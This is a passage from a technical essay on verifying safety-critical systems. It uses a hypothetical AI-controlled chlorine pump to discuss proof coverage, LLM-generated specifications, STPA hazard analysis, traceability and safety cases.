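Engineers can also look at which parts of the model a proof used. *How to Avoid the Pitfalls of Mixing Formal and Simulation Coverage* describes proof-based coverage, which counts only those parts as covered. To prove that the chlorine never exceeds 4 mg/L, the engineers used the sensor's accuracy, the rate at which chlorine rises, and the rule for switching the pump off. The proof would still work if they deleted the rule for switching the pump on, which strongly suggests that they also need a property that sets a minimum chlorine level. But a part that counts as covered can still cause harm. The proof relies on the pump switching off when the chlorine is high, but the pump might still keep running when a worker presses stop.

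Researchers are still developing these methods. *ProofPulse* (2026) provides proof coverage for Dafny, a programming language with built-in verification. *MicroAssert* (2026) combines proof-based coverage with mutation testing to assess automatically generated properties for five processor designs.

### Scoring properties that AI wrote

AI models can now write formal properties in addition to programs and proofs, and researchers use similar methods to score these properties. The scoring requires correct programs as well as faulty ones. For example, the property "the pump never runs" is useless, but it catches four of the five faulty controllers, as many as the two chlorine limits together. Only testing it on the correct controller, which it also rejects, reveals the problem.

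In this research, a specification usually has a precondition, which defines the valid inputs, and a postcondition, which defines the correct outputs. *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* (2023) tested whether AI models could turn programmers' comments into postconditions. Some of the generated postconditions could detect bugs, catching 64 real ones from the history of industrial Java projects.

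In *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (2024), Lahiri altered the correct outputs of programs and measured the fraction of altered outputs that each specification rejected. With a few exceptions, specifications that people had labelled strong scored above 0.66 and weak ones scored below. One weak specification, for a program that counts substrings, required only that the count not be negative. *Can LLMs Reason About Program Semantics?* (2025) also found that mutation scores agreed with human judgment, but compared them on only 20 specifications.

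Newer benchmarks define success in different ways. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) checks whether a specification accepts correct outputs and rejects incorrect ones. *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) requires a proof that the specification accepts each correct output, and fails the specification if an AI model can prove that it accepts an incorrect one. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) turns specifications into programs and runs them on tests from coding competitions.

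*CLEVER* (2025) instead requires a proof that the specification is equivalent to a hidden, human-written one. The best system in the original evaluation produced such a proof for 3 of 161 problems. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) raised the number to 67 with newer AI models and several attempts.

| Benchmark | Problems | Best score for specifications | AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
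| VERINA, by Ye and colleagues | 189 | 52.3% | OpenAI o3 |
| COINS, by Yang and colleagues | 164 | 28.05% | Gemini 3 Pro Preview |
| Verus-SpecBench, by Agarwal and colleagues | 581 | 77.8% | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| *CLEVER*, as tested by Sosso and colleagues | 161 | 41.6% | Claude Opus 4.6 |

These scores are not comparable, and some are weak evidence of the specifications' quality. Yang and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro Preview to prove that specifications written by experts accepted every correct output. It succeeded on only 30% of the problems, so even perfect specifications might not have scored much above 28%.

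The VERINA score is from 2025, and a reliable newer one is hard to find. In *Beyond Type-checking*, Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Sol on the same problems in four configurations. But 357 of the 469 results that the testing software recorded as "not passing" involved errors in that software.

Agarwal and colleagues found that scores fell as they added more tests. Some of their most useful tests were "hacks", inputs that competitors write to break each other's programs. These exposed weak specifications that the official tests had missed. An AI judge overlooked 26% of the failures that the tests caught.

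Most of the failures on *CLEVER* were due to the benchmark. Sosso and colleagues found that up to 98.8% of the specifications from their best system were arguably valid, and that 80 of the 161 hidden specifications were arguably wrong. The *CLEVER* team accepted all 80 findings. Nair and colleagues describe a hidden specification for the area of a triangle in which a misplaced condition allows the answer 999 for a base of 2 and a height of 3. If people make this many mistakes when specifying short programs, a hand-written property about a water plant probably needs careful checking too.

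Vacuity is also a problem in these benchmarks. Nair and colleagues constructed a specification that accepted every correct output and rejected every incorrect one, but its precondition ruled out all the inputs that the program had to handle. Scoring the precondition separately, as *Spec-Harness* (2026) does, can expose this. Sosso and colleagues found that *CLEVER* counts any two self-contradictory specifications as equivalent, because no program satisfies either.

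### From random faults to catalogued harms

All these scores depend on the model and on the faults somebody chose. Neither includes a stuck fluoride pump, so the engineers' list of properties still scores five out of five. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) acknowledges that the choice of mutants limits which faults a test represents.

Researchers have tried to make the faults more realistic. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026), for example, uses incorrect programs that people submitted to coding contests. But these are still programming errors, and some harms don't require one. The KRACK attack worked on Wi-Fi devices that followed the standard.

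An auditor could instead take the faults from a catalogue of harm scenarios. The simplest way is to write one faulty system for each scenario and check whether the properties reject it. This can give the wrong answer, because a single violation at any moment is enough to reject a system. The upper limit rejects the controller that swings between 0 and 5 mg/L, but only because 5 is above the limit. A controller that swings between 0 and 3 mg/L also lets pathogens through, and it never exceeds the limit.

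The auditor therefore needs to consider every history in which the harm occurs. Let T = M∩A∩H, the histories that contain the scenario and meet the assumptions. If we treat T as a mutant, a mutation test checks only that at least one of its histories breaks the property:

T ⊄ P.

The verdict "excluded" requires every history in T to break the property. A model checker can test this by searching for a history in T that obeys the property. If it finds one, the verdict is "permitted", and the auditor can read the history to see how the harm happens.

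The share of scenarios with the verdict "excluded" then measures harm coverage. The audit started with four scenarios: a chlorine overdose, pathogens after dosing stops, a sensor that reads low, and too much fluoride. The upper limit excludes only the overdose, so harm coverage is 25%. Adding the lower limit raises it to 50%, whereas the mutation score rose from 40% to 80%. The auditor has to keep the sensor and fluoride scenarios in the total, even though the properties cannot exclude them, because the two limits would otherwise score 100%.

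Several groups have used parts of this idea. The car industry's strictest safety level allows at most 1% of the relevant faults that could violate a safety goal to go undetected, according to *Automated Safety Verification*. Engineers select these faults by the harm they could cause, but take the safety goal as given and use the faults to test the car's protective mechanisms. *Data-driven Mutation Analysis for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) also starts from a list of possible faults, but it scores sets of tests rather than properties.

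Singh and colleagues came closer with their Wi-Fi audit but reported a result for each attack rather than an overall score. It is unclear whether anyone has published a harm-coverage score for a list of formal properties.

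## How does STPA find constraints that a property lacks?

Somebody has to think of the faults first, whether they come from random changes or from a catalogue. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson and John Thomas developed at MIT, gives analysts questions for doing this. They work out who controls what in the system and ask how each command could lead to harm. They then turn the answers into constraints, which engineers can compare with the properties they have already proved.

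Older methods mostly start with component failures. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), for example, analysts list the ways each component could fail and trace the consequences. The *STPA Handbook* argues that such methods overlook accidents in which nothing fails. Engineers programmed the Mars Polar Lander to shut down its engines when sensors on its legs signalled a landing, but the sensors also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected these false signals, but nobody had put them in the software's requirements, and the engines shut down 40 metres above the surface.

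### Four steps at the water plant

In the first step, analysts name the losses and hazards and invert each hazard into a constraint. The losses at the water plant are illness among residents and injuries to workers. Three hazards could lead to them:

- Water leaves the plant with more than 4 mg/L of chlorine.
- Water leaves the plant with live pathogens in it.
- Chlorine gas escapes into a room where people work.

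Inverting these gives three constraints, and the engineers have proved only the first. The *STPA Handbook* advises analysts to list no more than about seven to ten hazards, because gaps are harder to see in a long list. It also tells them not to name components at this stage. "The sensor fails" is only one possible cause of a hazard, and analysts who start there may overlook the others.

Analysts can also write constraints for what should happen if a hazard occurs anyway. For the plant, one such constraint might be "if water with live pathogens leaves the plant, operators find out and close the outlet". The concentration limit doesn't require any such response.

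In the second step, analysts draw a control structure, a diagram of who gives commands to whom and what information comes back. The plant's control structure is small enough to write as a table.

| Controller | What it controls | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators | The agent | Set the target chlorine level | Chlorine level and alarms, as reported by the agent |
| Operators | The pump | Manual stop | The pump falls silent |
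| Agent | The pump | Run, stop, change speed | Reading from the chlorine sensor at the outlet |

Two weaknesses are already visible. Operators learn the chlorine level only from the agent, so a fault in the agent could hide a problem from them. The agent also receives no signal when an operator presses the manual stop.

In the third step, analysts ask whether each command could be unsafe if the controller withholds it, gives it, gives it at the wrong time, or applies it for too long or too briefly. The next table shows this analysis for the agent's command to run the pump.

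| The agent's command to run the pump | Unsafe case | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld | Chlorine is low and nobody has stopped the pump by hand | Pathogens in the water |
| Given | An operator has stopped the pump because of a leak | Escaping chlorine |
| Mistimed | The pump restarts so late that untreated water reaches the outlet | Pathogens in the water |
| Wrong duration | The pump keeps running after chlorine reaches the limit | Too much chlorine in the water |

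The 4 mg/L limit covers only the last row. The second row leads to a constraint on human override: "the agent never orders the pump to run while a manual stop is in force".

To see why the plant needs this constraint, suppose a worker smells chlorine in the pump room, presses the stop button and goes in to fix the leak. The pump stops, the chlorine level in the water starts to fall, and the agent responds by restarting the pump. The worker breathes in the gas. The original property permits this scenario because the water never contains more than 4 mg/L of chlorine. The rule "whenever an operator orders the pump to stop, it stops within ten seconds" also permits it, because the pump did stop.

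The fourth step is to explain how the unsafe command could come about, or how a safe command could go wrong on its way. Google, which uses STPA to prevent outages in its services, divides the possible causes into four groups. Applied to the restarted pump, they might be:

- **The controller:** the agent's software restarts and loses its record of the manual stop.
- **The feedback:** the stop button cuts off the pump but sends no signal to the agent.
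- **The path of the command:** the agent ordered the pump to run before the stop, but a slow network delivers the order afterwards.
- **The controlled equipment:** the pump starts by itself when the power comes back after a cut.

In the last two cases the agent gives no order during the manual stop, so it obeys the new constraint, but the worker still gets hurt. The engineers need a stronger property, "the pump never runs while a manual stop is in force", and probably a physical switch to enforce it.

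### Flaws in the feedback

Google's engineers have found that designers often understand the command path better than the feedback path. One of Google's programs automatically reduces the computing capacity reserved for services that don't use all of it. In 2021 this program received figures that were far too low for an important service and scheduled a cut. A delay of several weeks was supposed to give people time to intervene, but nobody was notified, and the cut caused a significant outage.

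*STPA for Software Systems* (Klein, Holthaus and Barroso, 2025) describes a flaw that STPA exposed in Google Maps before it caused an incident. Outside organisations send Google lists of closed roads. Software compares each list with the previous one and sends any changes to the map. If a street closes and the update fails to reach the map, the next list still includes the street, so the software finds no change and never sends the closure again. Drivers continue to see the road as open.

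Every component worked as designed. Even if an engineer had proved that the software detects every difference between two lists, the street would still have been missing from the map. An obvious remedy is to give the software feedback from the map so it can compare the new list with what drivers see. Klein and colleagues put the time needed to use STPA here at 26 engineer-hours, compared with months of work to fix the flaw later.

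### A table of every context

Even with the four questions, analysts still have to think of the circumstances in which a command is unsafe. Thomas (2013), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, described earlier uses of STPA as ad hoc and proposed a more systematic procedure. Each unsafe control action becomes a combination of four elements:

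(controller, action, type, context).

The type is whether the controller gives or withholds the action. The context is a set of values for the variables that matter. For example, the unsafe restart is (agent, run the pump, given, manual stop in force).

The analyst then lists every possible context in a table and, for each one, asks whether giving the command would be hazardous and whether withholding it would be. With three ranges for the chlorine reading and two settings for the manual stop, there are 3 × 2 = 6 contexts.

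| Chlorine reading (mg/L) | Manual stop | Hazardous to run the pump? | Hazardous not to? | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Off | No | Yes | Run |
| Below 0.5 | On | Yes | Yes | **Conflict** |
| 0.5 to 3.5 | Off | No | No | Either |
| 0.5 to 3.5 | On | Yes | No | Don't run |
| Above 3.5 | Off | Yes | No | Don't run |
| Above 3.5 | On | Yes | No | Don't run |

Software can generate the last column from the two before it. Let g(c) mean that giving the command is hazardous in context c, and w(c) that withholding it is. The controller must give the command wherever w(c) is true and must not give it wherever g(c) is true. The requirements are consistent if

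there is no context c in which g(c) ∧ w(c).

They are complete, in a limited sense, if every combination of values has a row and both questions have an answer in each row.

This table is complete but inconsistent. When chlorine is low and a manual stop is in force, running the pump endangers the worker and not running it endangers the residents. The mutation score did not reveal this conflict, but an analyst can see it in the table before anyone has built a controller.

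If the engineers decide to protect residents by closing the outlet, they need to add a variable for it, which doubles the table to 12 rows. The conflict then remains only in the row where the outlet is open, so the engineers also need to require the outlet to close before the chlorine gets low during a manual stop. Closing the outlet cuts off the town's water, so they may also want a backup supply.

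Tables grow quickly, as ten variables with three values each give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 contexts for a single command. Thomas proposed several ways to manage this, including rules for filling in large tables and logical simplification, which merges rows. For instance, once the engineers have resolved the conflict in the worker's favour, all three rows with a manual stop become one rule, "don't run the pump during a manual stop". Thomas's thesis applies the procedure to train doors and a nuclear power plant. Thomas's slides, *Generating Executable Software Requirements through Hazard Analysis*, list other applications, including a radiation therapy machine and an unmanned cargo spacecraft.

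### From the table to a model checker

Asim Abdulkhaleq and Stefan Wagner, at the University of Stuttgart, took the next step by translating such requirements into temporal logic, a notation for statements about how a system behaves over time. If □ means "at every moment", two of the rules for the pump become

□(stop → ¬run)

□(low ∧ ¬stop → run).

The first formula states that the agent never orders the pump to run while a manual stop is in force. The second states that the agent always orders the pump to run when the reading is low and there is no manual stop. Engineers can give both formulas to a model checker, along with a model of the agent's software. Sowoidnich built a plug-in for the university's XSTAMPP software that supports this extended form of STPA, which is based on ideas from Thomas and Abdulkhaleq.

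This connects hazard analysis to proof, but the formulas can leave out some of what the analysts learned. The formulas above contain no deadlines, so they don't capture the "mistimed" and "wrong duration" rows. The engineers would have to add time limits, such as "within 30 seconds".

The formulas also refer to the readings the agent receives, not to what is in the water. If the sensor reads 2 mg/L when the true level is zero, "low" is false, and the agent can leave the pump off without breaking the second rule. The fourth step of STPA is meant to find this kind of bad feedback. An auditor should check that each cause found in that step leads to a property, a design change or a written assumption. Otherwise the model checker may report that the properties hold even though the analysts already know a way the system can fail.

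### How well does it work?

The *STPA Handbook* states that in every comparison with older methods, STPA found all the scenarios they did and many more, at much lower cost. Leveson and Thomas, who wrote the handbook, have an obvious interest in this conclusion, and the evidence from elsewhere is more mixed.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) reports that two engineers worked part-time for five months on Google's first STPA pilot. They found defects whose early discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That is a good result for less than one engineer-year of work, and the pilot is often cited as evidence that STPA takes little effort. However, Thomas co-wrote the original account, and warning signs are easier to recognise after an incident has happened. The figures also don't show what the same engineers would have found in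 five months with another method.

Google has since reported finding hundreds of scenarios, and each analysis took engineer-weeks. The scenarios' potential impacts varied widely. To judge the method's efficiency, we would also need to know how many were trivial or already known.

A blind comparison avoids hindsight bias because the analysts don't know which accident they are supposed to predict. The *STPA Handbook* reports that in some cases where nobody had told the analysts about a past accident, only STPA found its cause. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for the US power industry, ran a blind comparison of six approaches, including FMEA and STPA, for digital control systems in nuclear plants.

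EPRI's conclusion was less favourable to STPA than the *Handbook*'s. According to a meeting summary from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, EPRI found that no single method was sufficient and that analysts had to combine several. The two results are compatible, since a method can find an accident that others miss and still miss other things. EPRI and Sandia National Laboratories later combined STPA with fault trees, diagrams that trace an accident back to combinations of failures.

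The water plant shows why combining the methods might help. Analysts using FMEA would go through the parts one by one and probably notice that the pump could stick on or the sensor could read low. They would be less likely to notice the restart after a manual stop, because the button, pump and agent can all work as designed. But STPA does not estimate how often a pump sticks, which the engineers need to know when they decide whether to buy a second pump. In another document, the NRC similarly describes STPA as potentially more effective than FMEA and fault trees for hazards with systemic causes, citing research by people who did not develop STPA.

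Aviation regulators have also compared STPA with their usual methods. *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) describes a project sponsored by the US Federal Aviation Administration. Specialists from American, European and Brazilian regulators, the UN's aviation agency and NASA learned STPA and applied it to real systems that other teams had already assessed in the standard way. The organisers then revealed problems that had emerged in operation, which neither group had known about. The participants had found real flaws that the standard assessments missed.

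This is a stronger design than Google's pilot, but the report's eleven key findings don't include a count of the flaws that each method found or missed. Several of the findings are opinions. For instance, most participants believed STPA would have caught the Boeing 737 MAX's problems more reliably than current practice, but they already knew about its two fatal crashes, so hindsight may have affected their judgment. Thomas was also one of the report's two writers.

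Evidence from AI is more limited. Mylius applied STPA to a published sketch of a safety case for frontier AI and found causes of harm that unstructured analysis may miss. *STPA for Program Management* (2025) describes a much more modest use on a programme that selects training materials about generative AI for Google's product teams. Two facilitators and the programme's owner spent a total of about 50 hours on the analysis and judged the results accurate but "not exhaustive".

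Okamura, Lavesson and Gorschek, in *Improving System Safety in Aviation*, studied an AI-driven pipeline to support STPA's first step, in which analysts identify losses and hazards. This could save time, but a model trained on existing hazard analyses might repeat their omissions. It is hard to find a study in which separate teams analysed the same AI system, one with STPA and the other with another method, and compared their results with what went wrong.

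### Complete for what was drawn

Klein and colleagues describe the output of STPA as a "comprehensive list" of all the ways a system can have a loss. This claim has some basis, because a controller either withholds a command or gives one that can be wrong in itself, in its timing or in its duration, and it is hard to think of a fifth type. The table of contexts is also complete for its variables, because software can generate every combination of their values.

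But a table covers only the variables that someone chose to include. Chlorine kills pathogens less effectively in alkaline water, so a reading of 0.6 mg/L might be enough one day and too little the next. The table has no column for alkalinity, so its third row applies on both days and allows the agent to leave the pump off. Software that checks the table for completeness won't detect the missing column, because every row is filled in.

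Analysts can also miss a constraint when the control structure omits a controller. Suppose the supplier can update the agent's software remotely, and an update clears the manual stop. The supplier does not appear in the control structure, so the analysts never ask when an update would be unsafe.

The answers in the table also depend on judgment. An analyst decided that running the pump is safe when chlorine is low and there is no manual stop. Another analyst who knew that the pump leaks at high speed might disagree.

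Drawing a good control structure takes skill. Holthaus's *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* describes a two-day workshop in which seven participants drew diagrams of seven different systems. They made a solid start, but it was hard to teach them the right level of detail in the time available. Google later taught all four steps of STPA in a three-day workshop. Participants enjoyed it, but most never tried STPA on their own systems.

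Skilled engineers can also get poor results. *Quality Control for Real-World STPA* (Thomas and Young, 2026) describes an audit of a US government project whose talented engineers had spent several years applying STPA to an important information system without producing what the project's sponsors expected. The auditors compared the work with J3307, a standard for STPA that the engineering body SAE published in March 2025. Of its 70 items, 57 scored zero, meaning the team had not addressed them at all. Ten scored one out of three, one scored two, none scored three, and two did not apply.

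Thomas and Young attribute the poor results to how the team carried out the analysis, not to STPA. The team used STPA's terminology but skipped most of its required activities. It had no experienced facilitator, no formal training and no plan for reviewing the work. Thomas and Young contrast this with a US Air Force project that trained its team, used a facilitator and finished in about one to two weeks, before flight tests of an aircraft flown by AI.

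Poor execution is a plausible explanation, but it could be used to excuse any disappointing analysis. The standard helps because an auditor can score how a team worked without knowing what it found. If teams with high scores also missed important hazards, that would be evidence against the method. One failed project with a low score can't settle the question, especially since the standard came out only in 2025 and the team may have done much of its work before then.

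Proponents have a better answer to the problem of missing variables. STPA starts with a simple diagram and adds detail later, so people can review the whole system at once. Holthaus reports that a typical control structure at Google has 10 to 15 boxes and even smaller ones can be useful. A reviewer is more likely to notice that the supplier is missing from a diagram of that size than from a wiring plan with hundreds of parts. The *STPA Handbook* also tells analysts to return to their list of hazards when later steps uncover new ones. An analyst who asks why the agent might restart the pump could discover the remote updates, add the supplier to the diagram and analyze the new commands.

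Not everyone who promotes STPA wants it to replace other methods. *A New STPA Standard for Aircraft Safety Assessment and Development Assurance* (Thomas, 2025) presents guidance for using STPA alongside the standard processes for certifying civil aircraft. An engineer who finds the leaking pump through FMEA can then give the STPA analysts a variable they lacked.

An auditor can test for omissions more directly by asking a second team to draw the control structure without seeing the first team's diagram. Comparing two diagrams of 15 boxes takes far less time than comparing two tables with thousands of rows. If only the second diagram includes the supplier, the first team's table is missing every context in which an update could be dangerous, and the team has a new controller to analyse.

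## Does tracing every hazard to a requirement show that nothing is missing?

Once analysts have a list of hazards, engineers need to show that they dealt with each one. They usually do this through traceability, which means recording how each hazard connects to the finished system. For one of the hazards at the water plant, the chain might be:

- **Hazard:** chlorine gas escapes into a room where people work.
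- **Constraint:** the pump must not run after a worker has stopped it by hand.
- **Formal clause:** □(manual stop → pump off).
- **Code:** the part of the controller that reads the stop button.
- **Evidence:** the model checker's result and a test of the button.

Each connection is a trace link. Engineers can follow the links from a hazard to check that somebody dealt with it, or from a piece of code to find out why it is there. NASA's software engineering handbook recommends links in both directions, partly so that engineers address every requirement and build only what the requirements call for.

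### Empty rows and empty columns

A trace matrix shows many links at once. This one connects four hazards at the plant to four clauses.

| Hazard | Chlorine at most 4 mg/L | Chlorine at least 0.2 mg/L | Pump off during a manual stop | Pump speed changes by at most 10% a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too much chlorine in the water | Link | | | |
| Live pathogens in the water | | Link | | |
| Escaping chlorine gas | | | Link | |
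| Too much fluoride in the water | | | | |

The fluoride row is empty, so the engineers have a hazard with no clause to prevent it.

The last column is also empty, because nobody recorded a reason for the rule about pump speed. The rule might be left over from an older pump, in which case the engineers can delete it. But perhaps somebody added it after a sudden change in pressure burst a pipe. The list of hazards would then be missing "a pipe bursts", and deleting the rule would bring the danger back.

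An empty column can therefore be a sign of a hazard that nobody listed. Checking for empty rows won't reveal such a hazard, because it has no row. Before anyone thought of fluoride, this matrix had three rows with a link in each, so it looked complete.

### What the standards require

DO-178C is the main standard for software in civil aircraft. It requires links in both directions between the system requirements given to the software team, the more detailed software requirements and the source code. Engineers must also link requirements to test cases, and test cases to procedures and results. They need fewer of these links when a failure would have less serious consequences.

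The standard also covers empty columns, where a software requirement does not come from a higher-level one. Engineers must explain why the requirement exists and report it to the people who assess the safety of the whole system.

ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics and software in cars, starts tracing from hazards. Engineers rate each hazardous event and set a safety goal for those that need more than ordinary quality control. They must be able to trace every safety requirement to its source, to the lower-level requirements or design that implement it, and to the plan for verifying it. Under DO-178C, the software team starts tracing from the system requirements, and other engineers identify the hazards in a separate process, so software can trace completely to a system requirement that is wrong.

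### Trace records in practice

In *Strategic Traceability for Safety-Critical Projects*, Mäder, Jones and colleagues (2013) examined 10 submissions that manufacturers had prepared for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. They found nine widespread problems that made it harder for the regulator to assess safety promptly. In *Software and Systems Traceability for Safety-Critical Projects*, Cleland-Huang, Rayadurgam and colleagues (2015) add that almost all the submissions had serious deficiencies. Some lacked whole paths between types of document, and others had missing or redundant links. Reviewers found it very hard to work out why individual links were there.

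Cleland-Huang and colleagues also summarise *Mind the Gap* (2014), in which Patrick Rempel and three co-authors compared seven software projects with four guidelines, including DO-178B (the predecessor of DO-178C) and the software part of ISO 26262. The projects, from the car, aviation, medical and space industries, had similar problems. The samples are small, but the FDA submissions are revealing because the manufacturers knew a regulator would read them.

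In a talk that the 2015 report summarises, Cleland-Huang partly blamed the guidelines, which require links between almost every pair of document types and give weak reasons for them. Manufacturers supply only some of the links, and certifiers tend to accept this. Engineers also often add links late, mainly to satisfy the regulator.

By the time of an audit, it may be too late to recover missing traceability links. *When Traceability Goes Awry* (2022) describes an investigation at a company that failed because the links the researchers needed were generally missing, and in most cases they could not reconstruct them from the existing documents.

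### Recovering links with language models

AI models could reduce the work this reconstruction takes. In one approach, software picks out the code that most resembles a requirement, and a language model then judges whether the two are related.

In *How Requirements Quality Makes (or Breaks) Traceability Link Recovery*, Hey and Frattini (2026) tested five methods for recovering links between code files and 189 descriptions of how people use two programs, one for tourism and one for healthcare. They compared the results with 594 links made by hand. We calculate that there are about 36,000 possible pairs of a description and a code file, so a method that wrongly linked 2% of the unrelated pairs would produce more false links than there are true ones.

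Hey and Frattini also labelled 28 types of defect in the descriptions. Some made recovery worse, such as sentences that do not begin with a noun phrase, which may leave it unclear who is acting. Others, such as implementation details, improved it. Which method worked best depended on the quality of the descriptions.

Tracing benefits from implementation details, which is a problem for an auditor because a hazard such as "live pathogens in the water" may share no words with the code that prevents it. *Synergistic Enhancement of Requirement-to-Code Traceability* (2025) describes this vocabulary mismatch as an inherent limit of methods based on matching text. Trained models can do better, but they need large amounts of high-quality labelled data. *TraceLLM* (2026) reports that when language models learn from examples in the prompt, the choice of examples can significantly affect the links.

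*Large Language Models for Requirements Engineering* (2026) asks frontier models to explain the links they find among records of the Rust programming language project. People grade the explanations separately from the links, which is useful because a model can find a correct link and give a bad reason for it.

*ReqToCode* (2026) points out that all these methods work retrospectively. They can find links that somebody forgot to record, but they can't detect that a clause was never written. No correct link exists for the fluoride hazard, but a model used to complete the matrix might link it to the 4 mg/L limit on chlorine, since both are about chemicals in drinking water. The matrix would then look complete, which would hide the gap from the engineers.

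### A link is not a proof

Even a correct link shows only that two items are related. Suppose the plant replaces its chlorine sensor with a cheaper one, accurate to within 0.4 mg/L instead of 0.1. The controller still switches the pump off when the reading reaches 3.5, but the true concentration may now be 3.9. It can rise by another 0.2 before the pump stops, to 4.1, which is over the limit. The proof no longer holds, although every link in the matrix is still correct.

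A link can also be misleading from the start. On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 ran off the end of a runway in Warsaw, killing a pilot and a passenger. Poland's accident commission describes the aircraft's braking logic in its *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994).

An A320 slows down on the runway partly by using spoilers, panels on the wings that reduce lift, and thrust reversers, which direct engine thrust forwards. Both can be dangerous in flight, so the software kept them locked until it detected a landing. The reversers unlocked only when the shock absorbers on both main landing gears had compressed, which took a load of at least 6,300 kg on each. The spoilers unlocked under the same condition, or when the wheels on both sides were turning faster than 72 knots.

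The crew had heard warnings of sudden changes in the wind, so they approached about 20 knots faster than normal. They also banked the aircraft to the right to counter a crosswind. The right landing gear touched down 770 metres along the runway. The wings were still producing lift, and the left gear did not register contact until nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. The spoilers and reversers unlocked only then. The wheel brakes, which depended on a separate test of wheel speed, started working about four seconds later. The tyres slid on a layer of water. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment.

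Rain weakened the braking, but the nine-second delay came from the bank and the remaining lift. The aircraft used 755 metres of runway during the delay. The commission estimated that stopping would have taken about 310 metres more than the aircraft had. We can't compare these figures directly, because the aircraft slowed a little during the delay, but they suggest that the delay mattered a great deal.

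The commission found that the aircraft was serviceable, and the braking logic worked as designed. Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist, suggested that the requirements themselves may have been at fault. Let G mean that the aircraft is on the ground, and C that both shock absorbers have compressed. The rule for the reversers is relevant to two hazards, but it depends on a different fact about the world for each.

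| Hazard | Rule | Fact the rule depends on | True at Warsaw? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversers deploy in flight | Stay locked unless C | C ⇒ G | Yes |
| Aircraft can't brake properly after landing | Unlock when C | G ⇒ C | Not for nine seconds |

A trace matrix could link both hazards to the rule, but the rule prevents only the first, because an aircraft can be on the ground before both shock absorbers compress. The verdict on the Warsaw accident would be "assumed away" if a model included the assumption that G and C are always true together, and "permitted" if the model allowed an aircraft to roll on one landing gear.

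The commission gave the crew's decisions as the cause, because they continued the landing in too strong a tailwind when they could still have climbed away and tried again. But the commission also found that the design had limited their ability to brake, and recommended that Airbus look into an emergency override for the locks. An override would help with the second hazard but weaken the protection against the first, because a crew might deploy the reversers in flight by mistake.

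### Asking for an argument instead of a link

An auditor can ask for more than a link. For each hazard, the engineers should show that the clauses and assumptions together exclude it. This is the test for the verdict "excluded", where H now contains the histories in which the hazard occurs and P₁ to Pₖ are the clauses linked to it:

M∩A∩H ≠ ∅ and M∩A∩P₁∩…∩Pₖ∩H = ∅.

The test has to cover a whole row of the matrix because one clause is often not enough. For example, to keep pathogens out of the town's water, the plant needs both a minimum chlorine level and a rule that closes the outlet during a manual stop. Linking the hazard to both clauses does not show whether they are sufficient together.

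Some of the argument will not be mathematical. For example, the engineers need measurements to support the assumption that 0.2 mg/L of chlorine kills the pathogens.

Meeting the stronger demand takes more work, but the engineers could save effort by recording fewer links. In the same talk, Cleland-Huang suggested that it might be better to focus on linking hazards, safety claims and the evidence for those claims.

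Links still help engineers find out what a change affects. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2023) note in *Leveraging Traceability to Integrate Safety Analysis Artifacts into the Software Development Process* that safety arguments are hard to keep up to date when safety analysis is disconnected from development. If the engineers had linked the sensor's accuracy to the argument about the 4 mg/L limit, the new sensor would have prompted them to recheck that argument.

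### What specifications for AI agents trace

Kumar and Jha argued in July 2026 that AI oversight lacks a mature discipline for writing specifications. They concluded that software engineering, database design and cryptography each have a shared vocabulary, design principles, standards for combining specifications from different teams, and procedures for approving and changing them, while specification for AI oversight has none of these. Some languages for controlling access to computer systems come close, but they were not designed to express rules about an AI model's behaviour. Kumar and Jha based this diagnosis on their own reading of existing systems and left a structured survey for later work.

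Kumar and Jha propose traceability as one of six design principles, but their links start from an agent's actions rather than from hazards. When software blocks an action, the log must identify the version of the specification, the clause, and the person or body responsible for it. They have implemented this in a prototype for agents that load data warehouses, but have not yet reported any measurements of how well it works.

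They also wrote three example specifications, for agents that load a data warehouse, book travel and advise clinicians on drug doses. None of them links each clause to the hazard it is meant to prevent. The clinical specification mentions incorrect doses and leaks of patient information, but only as things an attacker might try to cause. It contains no argument that its clauses would prevent them.

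Suppose an auditor adds the hazard "the agent recommends a dose that is too high". The clinical specification requires each recommendation to cite an approved pharmacology source, and the software checks it against the patient's allergies and current medicines. An adult dose recommended for a small child with no allergies or other medicines can still meet both conditions. The verdict is "permitted", because no clause mentions the patient's age or weight. Investigators could later use the log to see which version of the specification was in force and who had approved it.

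## How do reviewers find the gaps in a safety case?

Engineers can use a safety case to set out the reasoning that a trace link leaves out. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), British nuclear engineers have used safety cases formally since 1965. Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their safety policies.

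### The claim that nothing is missing

Many safety cases consist of claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a precise statement, such as "the chlorine never exceeds 4 mg/L". Evidence is what people have measured, tested or proved. An argument is the reasoning from evidence to a claim, or from several smaller claims to a larger one.

At the water plant, the top claim C might be "the agent is safe enough to run the chlorine pump". The engineers could split it into one claim for each hazard: C₁ for too much chlorine, C₂ for pathogens and C₃ for escaping gas. Even if they prove all three, C does not follow. They also need a statement W, "these are the only ways the agent could seriously harm anyone". The step is then

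(C₁ ∧ C₂ ∧ C₃ ∧ W) ⇒ C.

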